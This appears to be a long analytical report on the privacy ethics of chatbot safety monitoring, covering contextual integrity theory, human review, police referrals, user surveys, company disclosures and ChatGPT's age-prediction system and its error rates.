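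When an employee reads a chat, the recipient changes from a machine to a stranger. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) mentions human reviewers among users' known worries. Human review sometimes protects the user, since a reviewer can clear a novelist whom a classifier has mistaken for a poisoner, but the novelist has already lost their privacy by then. When danger is rare, most flags can be false alarms, so most of this loss of privacy would fall on harmless users.

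A report to the police takes information out of its original setting entirely. Nissenbaum built her 2004 article on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of life has its own rules for distributing what matters in it, and who called it tyranny when power crosses from one sphere into another. Something a person wrote at 2 a.m. to calm down can become grounds for a search or an arrest. Only a grave and likely danger to someone else seems to justify that.

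Companies tend to describe all four flows as safety measures, but each needs its own justification. For example, a user who accepts an automatic check of a chat hasn't necessarily agreed to let a person read it.

Nissenbaum's point about frightened patients applies to all of them. If people with suicidal or violent thoughts believe that a chatbot will report them, some will stop mentioning those thoughts, and the monitor will lose the disclosures it depends on. We can infer the direction of this effect from her argument but not its size, which could range from trivial to large enough to cancel the benefit of monitoring.

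### Whether software can be a recipient

A company might reply that a classifier isn't a recipient, because it reads a message, produces a number and doesn't keep the message. In Nissenbaum's theory, recipients act in a social role such as doctor, teacher or friend, and a classifier has no such role. It can't tell others what it read or form a lower opinion of anyone. The company's computers must already process the message to answer it, so the check adds no new party to the flow of information.

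On this view, the change is in how the information is used. Use isn't one of the theory's five parameters, which is a weakness. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, urged her to add a parameter for use, and she says she is increasingly persuaded. Until she adds one, an evaluator can treat the new use as a change in the transmission principle, as the table does, though this stretches the concept a little.

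Telephone law, however, provides an argument for limiting the monitoring of chats. A US statute that Nissenbaum discusses lets phone companies listen to calls when necessary to provide the service or protect their property, but forbids random monitoring except for mechanical or quality checks. She calls this a brilliant compromise and warns that laxer rules could discourage intimate and political conversations. Automated monitoring could also discourage them, because people hold back for fear of what might happen to them, and a machine can trigger consequences too. The comparison is imperfect because a phone company connects two people, while a chatbot company supplies one side of the conversation.

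Users also seem to think of software as a recipient. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), disabled people described in depth what the assistant should do with their disclosures, but had less developed norms for the company behind it. These norms may not extend to a monitor, because the participants had chosen to talk to the assistant and users don't choose to talk to a monitor.

The records a monitor creates are at least as important as the chats it reads. Nissenbaum discusses the American store chain Target, which worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. Shoppers may accept that a store knows what they bought and still be appalled that it knows they are pregnant. She rejects the idea that a company may treat an inferred fact as freely as the harmless data it came from. By the same reasoning, a label such as "possible eating disorder" is health information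 even if the user only asked about calories.

Whether monitoring sends information to a new recipient is best judged by who can act on the output. If only the user sees the banner and the system stores nothing, there is effectively no new recipient. If a score goes into the user's account record, the company has received a new fact about the user, even if no employee ever opens the record. Anthropic stores the safety scores of flagged chats for years, so the claim that a monitor "reads and forgets" could be true only of chats that aren't flagged.

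### Search engine, diary and counsellor

The theory needs a setting before it can supply any norms, and a general-purpose chatbot has many. The fasting user could be treating it as any of three things:

- A search engine. Someone who looks up a fact doesn't expect the answer to refer to an illness they mentioned three weeks ago.
- A diary. It has no reader, so any flow out of it breaks the norm.
- A counsellor. A good one would remember the eating disorder, and forgetting it would be a failure of care.

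The same safety note is therefore intrusive in one setting and almost obligatory in another.

A White House proposal said companies should respect the "context" in which people provide data. In response, Nissenbaum compares four meanings of the word: a technical platform, a business model, an industry and a social sphere. She argues that only the social sphere gives norms moral weight. A doctor owes patients the same confidentiality on the phone as in the surgery, because the norms depend on what people are doing and not on the device they use. She attributes the outrage over Google Buzz, a social network Google built on its email service, to a failure to see that people use email in many social settings at once.

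Contextual integrity is difficult to apply to chatbots because one conversation can start as a search and turn into a confession. Software also has to read the chat to find out which setting it belongs to, so the norms of that setting can govern only what happens after that first reading, such as whether the system stores a note or sends the chat to a reviewer.

Companies may also claim the freedoms of each role without accepting its duties. A counsellor is allowed to remember a client's illness because they have training, belong to a professional body and have a duty of confidentiality. A company that claims the same freedom should accept similar duties.

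Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, trace the problem to the technology. Designers of older systems knew the setting in advance and could choose protections for it, whereas the same chatbot now corrects grammar and answers medical questions. They are concerned with protecting prompts from the provider, not with safety monitoring, but one of their remedies, offering separate products for uses with very different privacy needs, is relevant to both. They point to ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, which manage health data separately.

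Separate products would make the norms much clearer, but they would also hide some dangers. If a user mentions anorexia in the health product and asks about fasting in the ordinary one, the separation that protects the disclosure also keeps it from the monitor. A company could pass along a warning such as "be careful with advice about food" without the diagnosis, but even the warning would reveal a good deal about the user.

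### The therapist's duty to warn

Confidentiality can survive an exception, as it has in therapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him briefly, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other US states now have such a duty, while some only permit therapists to give a warning.

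The exception has become part of the transmission principle, which is now that patients speak in confidence unless they seriously threaten someone. A therapist who warns the victim follows this norm, so the warning doesn't need the second stage of the test.

An AI company can fairly say that a potential victim deserves the same protection whoever hears the threat, even if it was made in a conversation with a chatbot. If an employee has read a detailed and credible plan to kill someone, staying silent is very hard to defend.

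The comparison with therapists is a weaker defence of the monitoring that finds the threat. A therapist acts on what a patient says in the room and doesn't search millions of people's conversations for someone who might be dangerous. Therapists also usually know the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while a monitor has only text, which may be a joke, a song lyric or a scene from a novel.

Therapists also normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, and courts and licensing boards can examine what they did. Chatbot users get much less explanation and outside review. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) cites Christakis's analysis of how companies refer chats to the police. Companies make these decisions privately and at scale, under emergency disclosure rules that lawmakers designed for email. They disclose little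 about their criteria, number of referrals or error rates, so users don't know the exceptions to confidentiality in the way a therapist's patients do.

The comparison therefore supports reports to the police only when a person has judged the threat serious, someone identifiable is in danger, and the company has told users beforehand when it makes such reports.

### Whether a company can announce a norm

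Companies tell users about monitoring in policies and help pages, and could argue that this creates the norm. Notice and consent are both possible transmission principles in Nissenbaum's theory. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which consent affected users' judgments, while the identity of the recipient had no detectable effect. Norms can also grow out of practices that people at first disliked. Most air passengers, for example, now put their bags through a scanner without feeling wronged.

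In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum objects to relying on notice and consent because it assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She argues that better-written policies would not fix this. Someone who signs up for help with homework can't foresee what they will tell the chatbot during a divorce two years later.

Her other objection is that if a company's business model or software determined the norms, nobody could criticise the company for breaking them. Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had changed privacy norms would then be true by definition, since Facebook had changed what information flowed. Legality doesn't determine the norms either. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) point out in *Position* that taking a stranger's photograph on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy.

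An announcement can still contribute to a norm, because monitoring can't become one unless people know about it and can accept or contest it. But a court created the therapist's exception after hearing both sides, and legislatures could change it afterwards. A company that rewrites its own terms decides alone on a matter in which it has an interest. If every major chatbot monitors conversations, the company's users may also have no alternative, so their continued use is weak evidence that they agree.

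### The bias towards existing habits

The theory presumes in favour of entrenched norms, and Nissenbaum concedes that this makes it conservative. Existing norms, she writes, usually represent a settled compromise between many interests, so they deserve protection until someone shows that a new practice is better. The second stage exists to allow good changes, because a theory that always rejected change would be useless for technology.

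She also anticipates the complaint that some norms are entrenched only because they suit the powerful. She replies that the evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose such norms, but she offers little argument for this.

For chatbots, the presumption may not favour either side yet. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years is a short time for norms to settle. Critics can say that people have always expected private notes to stay private, and companies can reply that online services have always scanned for abuse, so each side uses a different older practice as its baseline. Nissenbaum now says that an evaluator doesn't need a baseline and can go straight to interests, values and purposes. That is probably the better approach here, although it gives up the main advantage of the first stage, a verdict without a debate about values.

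Time may favour the companies, because after ten more years monitoring will be the established practice and its critics will have the burden of proof. *Trojan Horse*, a critique of the theory, predicts that neutral judges who applied it would generally side with companies against individuals, and concludes that the theory threatens the values it is supposed to protect. Nissenbaum can reply that only legitimate norms count, however old a practice is. But a court or regulator would have to be willing to test legitimacy, which is much harder than observing what everyone already does.

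### People described in chats

Many chats are about someone other than the user. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother has confided to her that he is suicidal, and asks how to help him. The brother never agreed to the chatbot's terms and probably doesn't know about the chat, so her consent to monitoring can't substitute for his.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) extends contextual integrity to information flows that involve several people's information at once, and tests how well language models protect that information. Contextual integrity already distinguishes the sender from the subject, but it has no rule for which norms take precedence when the two belong to different settings.

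It makes the most sense to start with the setting in which the brother spoke and follow the information from there. Families usually allow a worried sister to ask for advice, so her question to the chatbot is probably appropriate. It's harder to find a family norm that allows a company to keep a note about her brother's state of mind or show it to an employee. A careful monitor would record at most that the user was asking on behalf of someone else.

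A monitor that attributes every health problem in a chat to the user might record the sister as suicidal, which would expose the brother's secret and attach it to the wrong person.

Third parties can also have the strongest interest in disclosure. If a user describes a plan to hurt his wife, the chat contains information about her too, and she would almost certainly want someone to pass it on, against the user's interest. Respecting the people described in chats therefore requires a company to consider how an information flow affects each of them, rather than always staying silent about them.

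### Models that apply the theory

Researchers have started to build contextual integrity into AI systems. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a tool that has a model identify the five parameters of each information flow and decide whether to share the information. In a test of AI agents that handle tasks such as email, the tool cut GPT-4o's rate of leaking information from 33% to 8%. In *ContextLens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a described practice complies with European law, and found that nearly all the cases in existing tests lacked facts that could change the answer.

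A safety monitor could use similar methods to keep irrelevant secrets out of its notes. But these tests measure whether a model follows norms that researchers or lawmakers have already chosen, and the dispute about monitoring is over what the norms should be. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine projects that applied the theory to language models and found that only one used the theory's definition of privacy. The others measured problems such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of regulations. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticise this research for leaving out the second stage, which is to judge whether a flow is ethically legitimate. Most of these tests also examine what an assistant tells other people, so an assistant could get a perfect score while the company that runs it read every conversation.

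## What users expect and what companies tell them

Contextual integrity compares a practice with the norms people already hold. For chatbots, researchers have to find those norms by asking users or watching what they do. They have learned a fair amount about attitudes to training, advertising and data sharing, but much less about attitudes to safety monitoring. Some of the evidence on monitoring comes from Canadian polls taken soon after a mass shooting.

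### A survey experiment with 300 ChatGPT users

Tran and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the US who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each respondent read 30 vignettes, short scenarios in which someone had shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate and how concerning this was. The researchers varied seven details at random:

- the recipient (a big tech company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurer, a charity or one of two kinds of university researcher)
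- the recipient's location (the US, the EU or China)
- the purpose, with eight options that included training AI models, personalising advertising, fighting terrorism and assessing mental health
- the content (all conversations, or only those on a subject such as health or relationships)
- whether anyone had asked the user for consent, only informed the user, or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymised
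- whether software had removed personally identifying information

Only the last three made a detectable difference. The table starts from a vignette with every safeguard, in which a US hospital receives all of the user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. It then shows how the average rating changed when one safeguard was weaker or missing.

| Change to the vignette | Appropriateness (starts at 41.4) | Concern (starts at 62.4) |
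|---|---|---|
| User informed but not asked | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User neither asked nor informed | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying information left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |

Even with every safeguard, the average rating was below the neutral 50, so none of these conditions made sharing acceptable to the average respondent. The three safeguards had small effects, together raising the rating by less than 8 points. Informing people raised it about as much as asking their permission, which suggests that respondents mainly objected to secrecy. But the vignettes did not specify whether the user had agreed when asked.

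None of the vignettes described safety monitoring, such as a system checking chats for danger, an employee reading a flagged conversation, or someone calling for help. The study therefore supports conclusions about monitoring only by analogy, and the analogy is loose because monitoring usually happens inside the company that already has the chat. The closest purposes in the vignettes were fighting terrorism and assessing mental health, and respondents rated neither detectably better or worse than improving the user's experience.

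Hurried reading could explain part of this result, because each vignette was a paragraph that gave the recipient and purpose at the start and the safeguards at the end. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made respondents spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because the survey took notably longer and respondents liked it less. Many people had apparently been spending less than five seconds on a whole paragraph. A company therefore shouldn't conclude from the result that users don't care why it reads their chats.

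The same respondents did distinguish between purposes when asked directly. On average, they were willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for more personalised answers (62.9 out of 100), but unwilling to have it used to improve content moderation on their social media (32.6). By analogy, users might accept a safety note that leads to a better answer about fasting, but object if the same note helped to restrict their account elsewhere.

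A company that monitors chats would also find it hard to offer the safeguards that respondents valued. It could run a first check on text with the names removed, but it can't alert a parent or send an ambulance for an anonymous user, so it has to keep a way to identify the user.

### Sensitive chats and what people put in them

In the same survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than texts and phone calls. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. So at least 29% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive and had also used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. The sample had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population, so these figures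 don't describe Americans in general.

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) similarly reports that a third of the users it surveyed, and 56% of those it classed as AI enthusiasts, told chatbots things they kept from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in such results.

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) examines the concerns users raise on their own rather than in response to a survey. It draws on about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, from December 2022 to July 2024. A classifier picked out 30,240 posts about security or privacy, only 1.2% of the total, and a language model sorted them by theme, with some posts falling under several themes. Of these posts, 43.7% concerned what data companies collect and why, 28.9% the security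 of the platforms and apps, 22.5% how companies use the data, especially for training or sharing with third parties, and 9.5% data retention.

Safety monitoring isn't among the main themes in the posts. This could mean that users accepted it, but they may not have known about it. The posts end about a year before OpenAI's 2025 statement, quoted by Techdirt (2025), that it sends chats to a small team of human reviewers when users plan to harm others.

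*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared by public link and that search engines had indexed. The study's system found private facts in 8% of them. Of the conversations with private facts, 49% contained something that identified the user, 40% a location and only 3% health information. The sample probably understates how much private information a monitor sees, because people presumably don't publish links to their most intimate chats. The system was only 77.5% accurate when compared with expert labels, so the 8% is a rough estimate.

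In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users become less careful as a conversation deepens. The reason may also be more mundane, such as users adding a name and address once a letter is finished. Either way, a privacy notice shown at sign-up, or even at the start of a chat, comes long before most of these disclosures.

### Polls on reports to the police and human review

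In February 2026 there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the 18-year-old suspect's account seven months earlier but had not told the police, because the account did not meet its threshold for a report. The following month, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 32% wanted reports to be required even if the activity was only potentially illegal, 45% only if it was illegal, and 9% not at all.

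Respondents broadly supported reporting, but they agreed less than the combined 77% suggests. The 45% set a condition that a company would often be unable to check, because a monitor can rarely establish that something is illegal, and talking about a crime is usually not a crime. Answers also differed widely by age and sex. Among women aged 55 or over, 46% wanted reports of potentially illegal activity, compared with 17% of men under 35.

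*The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) describes a survey of subscribers to *The Logic*, a Canadian business publication. Of those who responded, 77% supported a duty to report suspected imminent violence, while fewer than 1% "greatly" trusted tech companies with their personal information. The respondents aren't a representative sample of Canadians. Their two answers are compatible, because someone who distrusts a company may prefer a law that specifies what it must report.

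Neither question mentioned that a company has to check harmless users' chats to find dangerous users, and both were about other people. When Tran and colleagues asked respondents about "my ChatGPT data", the answers were much less favorable. A person can sincerely want companies to report killers and also want nobody to read their own chats, so a poll that covers only reporting killers will overstate support for monitoring.

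The litigation consultancy DOAR (2026) surveyed 1,010 US residents eligible for jury service. More than three quarters supported measures such as blocking discussion of suicide methods, giving out hotline information or escalating worrying chats to human reviewers. DOAR's announcement has no separate figure for human review, which intrudes on the user's privacy far more than giving out a hotline number does.

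None of these polls asked about automated scanning by itself, or about alerts to the parents of teenagers who use chatbots. In another part of the Angus Reid Institute's survey, the closest result, 84% of respondents supported giving parents reports on how their children use social media. Such a report could just list hours per app, so this is weak evidence that respondents would support telling parents what a child confided to a chatbot.

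In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) concludes that no large, nationally representative study has directly measured what users believe happens to a chat after they send it. Christakis does cite a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of Americans thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Taken literally, that view would rule out any safety note about an eating disorder, though the respondents probably weren't thinking of such notes.

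### Why people confide despite their worries

People who call their chats sensitive but still discuss their health in them may not mind much, may not know what happens to the chats, or may have no better alternative. Companies could cite continued use as a sign of consent, but how strong a sign it is depends on which explanation is right.

Some users do seem indifferent. Ali and colleagues found posters who put convenience first and dismissed the risks. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) summarises research on people who tolerate more leakage in return for a more useful chatbot. If users know about monitoring and don't mind it, their continued use is close to consent. But users who don't mind one practice, such as model training, may care a great deal about another, such as police access to their conversations. The same summary also describes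 users who share health details but withhold their names. They are trying to manage a risk, even if this fails because the company knows whose account it is.

According to *Beyond PII* (2025), Malki and colleagues found that users made little use of privacy controls, and that many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. People who have never heard of a practice can't consent to it by continuing to use the product. Clear notice would help, though some users would then confide less.

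Telling people about monitoring helps them much less if they have no alternative. Ali and colleagues describe posters who were resigned to data sharing as an unavoidable part of digital life. Switching to another chatbot wouldn't rule out human review, since all five services Christakis compared reserve the right to have people read chats. A model that runs on the user's own computer doesn't send chats to a company, but it needs suitable hardware and some skill, and is usually less capable. For someone who can't afford a doctor or therapist, agreeing to the terms is hardly a free choice, so monitoring has to be justified by its benefits and limits.

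Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing one group of users a plain notice about monitoring, offering a second group an equally good chatbot with less monitoring, and leaving a third group alone. If the notice changed what people disclosed, ignorance would be part of the explanation. If many people switched to the other chatbot, they had probably lacked an alternative. If neither had any effect, indifference would look much more likely.

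Consent has a further limit when the danger is to others. A company can't let everyone opt out of monitoring for planned violence, because the people planning it would opt out. But it could let adults turn off some of the monitoring that exists only for their own benefit.

### What the companies disclose

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They report that every developer appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, primarily for trust and safety investigations or quality assessments. They didn't compare what the companies disclose about automated safety scanning, because their main subject was training.

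The paper's summary table, however, lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. The table may describe the general rule, while the text describes the exceptions. If so, the exceptions matter most for monitoring, because a user who reads that a company deletes chats after a fixed period could easily miss that flagged chats follow a different rule.

Christakis looked more closely at human review, using policies, help pages and the products' interfaces as of 23 February 2026.

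| Chatbot | Where the company discloses human review | How long it keeps reviewed or flagged chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Mainly in its policy and help pages | No separate period clearly disclosed |
| Gemini | In a bold warning in its privacy hub, and in its policy | Reviewed chats for up to 3 years, even if the user deletes their activity |
| Claude | Mainly in its help and privacy pages | Flagged chats for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 |
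| Grok | In its help pages and policy | No separate period disclosed |
| DeepSeek | In its policy | No clear period |

Google gives the plainest warning, telling Gemini users not to enter confidential information or anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis treats it as a benchmark for warnings in the interface, but the quoted sentence is on a support page, which many users will never open. The advice also fits poorly with a product that people use to discuss their symptoms. Christakis points out that under European data protection principles, a company can't shift its responsibility to users by warning them.

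Anthropic and Google give the most specific retention periods. This makes them look worse than competitors that give no figure, although users of Grok or DeepSeek have less reason for confidence. The companies give broad reasons for human review, such as investigating misuse, keeping the service safe or "general security". Users can learn from these reasons that someone may read a chat, but not what kind of remark would lead to a review.

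Settings can mislead users too. Christakis found that companies typically keep the right to use chats for safety after a user has opted out of training. Companies can generally also store temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for a short time and access them to prevent abuse. Someone who opts out of training and uses a temporary chat could reasonably but wrongly believe that nobody will read the conversation.

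### How easily a user would find it

King and colleagues had trouble finding the relevant documents. They started from each company's main privacy policy and followed the links to more specific ones. When these didn't cover the chatbot in enough detail, they opened new accounts and collected the documents linked from the sign-up process, chat window and settings. They coded six documents for OpenAI alone. In nearly every case, they found practices in the secondary documents that the main policy didn't mention. A user who wonders whether an employee might read a question about fasting is unlikely to search through this many documents.

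Companies also announce important changes outside their privacy policies. In a letter to a Canadian minister after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its protocol for referring cases of violence to the police. The people whose chats the protocol covers should be told too. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that works on guidance for the industry, describes chatbots as detecting and responding to risk in "different, often opaque, ways". What a user learns about one product may therefore not apply to another.

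Better documents would still leave users unsure whether people review their own chats. The companies say that human reviewers see only some conversations, but they rarely specify what triggers a review, and users typically can't find out afterwards whether one took place. Christakis recommends a standard notice in the interface and, where feasible, a message to the user when a chat goes to a reviewer, or at least a log users can inspect.

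For most flags, sending the user a message that a person has read their chat would be fair and have few drawbacks. A novelist whom a classifier mistook for a poisoner, for example, would learn of the review and could complain. But a message to someone planning an attack could prompt them to act sooner or move to another service. A company could delay the message in those cases and send it by default in the rest.

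## Age, health and other traits inferred from chats

A monitor can obtain a user's age, health status or other traits in three ways. The user can state them ("I'm 16"), the account record can contain them (a date of birth from sign-up, for example), or a model can infer them from the user's wording, topics and habits. Inference may reveal a user's age or health even if they never mention either. All three sources can be wrong, but users know about their own statements and account records and may never see what a model infers.

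Suppose someone writes, "Can you quiz me on the periodic table? I've got mocks next week, my pump alarm kept me up half the night, and the trams are off again so mum's driving me in." A reader could guess the writer's age, illness and city, though the message states none of them. Mocks are practice exams that British pupils mostly sit between 15 and 18. A pump with a night-time alarm is probably for insulin, which suggests type 1 diabetes. Only a few British cities have trams, and searching the news for tram closures around the date of the message might narrow these to one. The guess about age could easily be wrong, though, because the writer could be a 30-year-old who has moved back in with her mother to retrain as a nurse.

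### What models can work out from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models are good at this kind of guessing. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, sex, income and place of birth. The first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. In one example, GPT-4 guessed that a commuter lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use mainly there. But the researchers had labelled the traits themselves by reading the comments, so the 85% covers only traits that a careful reader could work out.

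More recent work uses conversations with chatbots. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) took users' chat histories, removed everything they had explicitly disclosed about themselves, and had Llama 3.3, an openly available model from 2024, guess three traits from the rest. The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 | Median share of a user's messages needed for a stable correct guess |
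|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 | 70% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 | 5% (the smallest share tested) |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 | 5% (the smallest share tested) |

Current models would probably do better. But age, the trait safety systems most need, was the hardest of the three to infer, and a monitor would have to read most of a user's history to guess it reliably.

Illness is easier to infer when the conversation is about how someone feels. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 such conversations using profiles from a US health survey. One model played the user and was told to treat personal information as private by default. Another model, which saw only the conversation, tried to guess 21 traits. It could recover 33% to 41% of each profile, and 76.5% of its first guesses were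 correct. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% revealed all six that the researchers counted. Short conversations were not noticeably safer than long ones. A real person may be more guarded than a model playing one, but the results suggest that withholding a fact is weak protection against a system that can infer it.

Rewriting a text hides only some of the writer's personal traits. When frontier models edited the harder texts in *GRASP* (2026) to hide these traits, another model could still infer 45% to 52% of them. Some models can also identify the writer. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named 26% of 860 pseudonymous forum users at least once. This risk matters most when a chatbot company passes "anonymous" chats to someone else, since the company itself usually knows whose account it is.

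### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

OpenAI's age prediction system is the largest known use of inferred traits for chatbot safety. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company said it would put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. It began rolling the system out to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026.

The system starts with signals linked to the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't explain there how much each signal counts, so a user can't tell whether homework questions or late-night use decided the prediction.

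OpenAI applies its safeguards for teenagers when the system has too little information or cannot estimate a user's age with confidence. This protects more minors but also applies the safeguards to more adults, probably including many who have new accounts or are active at unusual hours.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved accounts that its system attributes to minors into ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). This version reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. It also shows no ads. In October, OpenAI announced that teenagers would no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if the question looks harmless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). An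 adult crime novelist whom the system takes for 16 could therefore lose help with researching weapons and break-ins.

Constantin reports that the age-prediction system now keeps checking new signals and moves users between age categories, so someone who has used the adult version for years can lose it. The account stays active, OpenAI sends an email, and the account settings show the current age category.

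### A face or an ID to correct a guess

An adult can get the full version back by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Biometric Update, a trade publication, points out that OpenAI calls the process "fast" and "simple" but does not plainly label it biometrics or facial recognition.

Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and doesn't pass it to OpenAI, which receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. These limits help, but an adult who wants to keep using ChatGPT as before still has to give another company a picture of their face or passport because a model estimated their age incorrectly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults in this position who objected to the loss of privacy. OpenAI may also receive a verified date of birth,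 which is more exact than the model's estimate.

An adult whom OpenAI predicts to be a teen doesn't have to verify their age and can keep using their account with the teen protections. But verification is also how people opt out of age prediction, and OpenAI offers that only to eligible accounts. Someone who wants neither age prediction nor the face check can email the company to object.

In OpenAI's defence, asking every adult for proof of age would expose far more faces and documents. Age prediction mostly limits the request to adults it misclassifies as minors, so the loss of privacy depends on how often it makes that error.

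### How often the guess is wrong

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often its age-prediction system mistakes adults for minors. The closest available figure is for the opposite error. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be 12 million people. The figure predates the improvements OpenAI announced in October 2026. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it did not commit to including error rates for age prediction.

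An academic test gives some idea of how often a system like this might mistake adults for minors. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads only the conversation. It has to support each conclusion with a quotation and check that the clue concerns the speaker now, rather than their child or their own schooldays. On 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues, half of them by minors, the detector found 90% of the minors, and 6% of the speakers it labelled as minors were adults.

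The second figure depends on that even split. The test results imply that the detector mistook about 6% of adults for minors. If one user in ten were a minor, which is roughly true of ChatGPT if the reported numbers are right, the detector would correctly label 90 minors in every 1,000 users and wrongly label about 56 adults. Nearly four in ten of the people it placed in a teen version would be adults. The detector might mistake fewer adults in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose adults who resembled teenagers. But when they asked the same underlying model directly, without the extra checks, it mistook about 18% of the adults for minors.

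Better software can fix only part of this, because some conversations don't contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues also asked 50 adults to judge 40 of the dialogues, most of them difficult. The adults were right 73% of the time, but only 55% on borderline cases, where guessing would give 50%.

Writing style can mislead models about a writer's age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched it correctly in 33 of 36 attempts, but DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 38 of 42. Without a list of ages to choose from, even Claude Fable 5 came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only about a quarter of the time. Three texts are too few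 to show how common such mistakes are, but they illustrate how a teenager who writes like an adult could miss out on protections meant for minors.

For five of the six models, more confident guesses were no more likely to be right. A company using one of those five would gain little by acting only on the model's confident guesses.

Age estimates from voice chats are also unreliable. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), models classified children under 13 as over 13 from their speech in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that gave estimates mistook some children aged 5 to 11 for adults. The company behind one model replaced it with a successor that refused to estimate ages at all, so error rates measured on one version may not apply to the next.

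ChatGPT's system has also missed apparently obvious cases. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The testers' habits may have looked adult, and OpenAI announced its stronger system a few weeks later. But if the system gave so little weight to a stated age, OpenAI was analysing when adults used ChatGPT and what they discussed while missing the best evidence available. Anthropic flags chats in which users say they are under 18, which intrudes less on everyone else but misses children who don't mention their age.

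### Records that users never see

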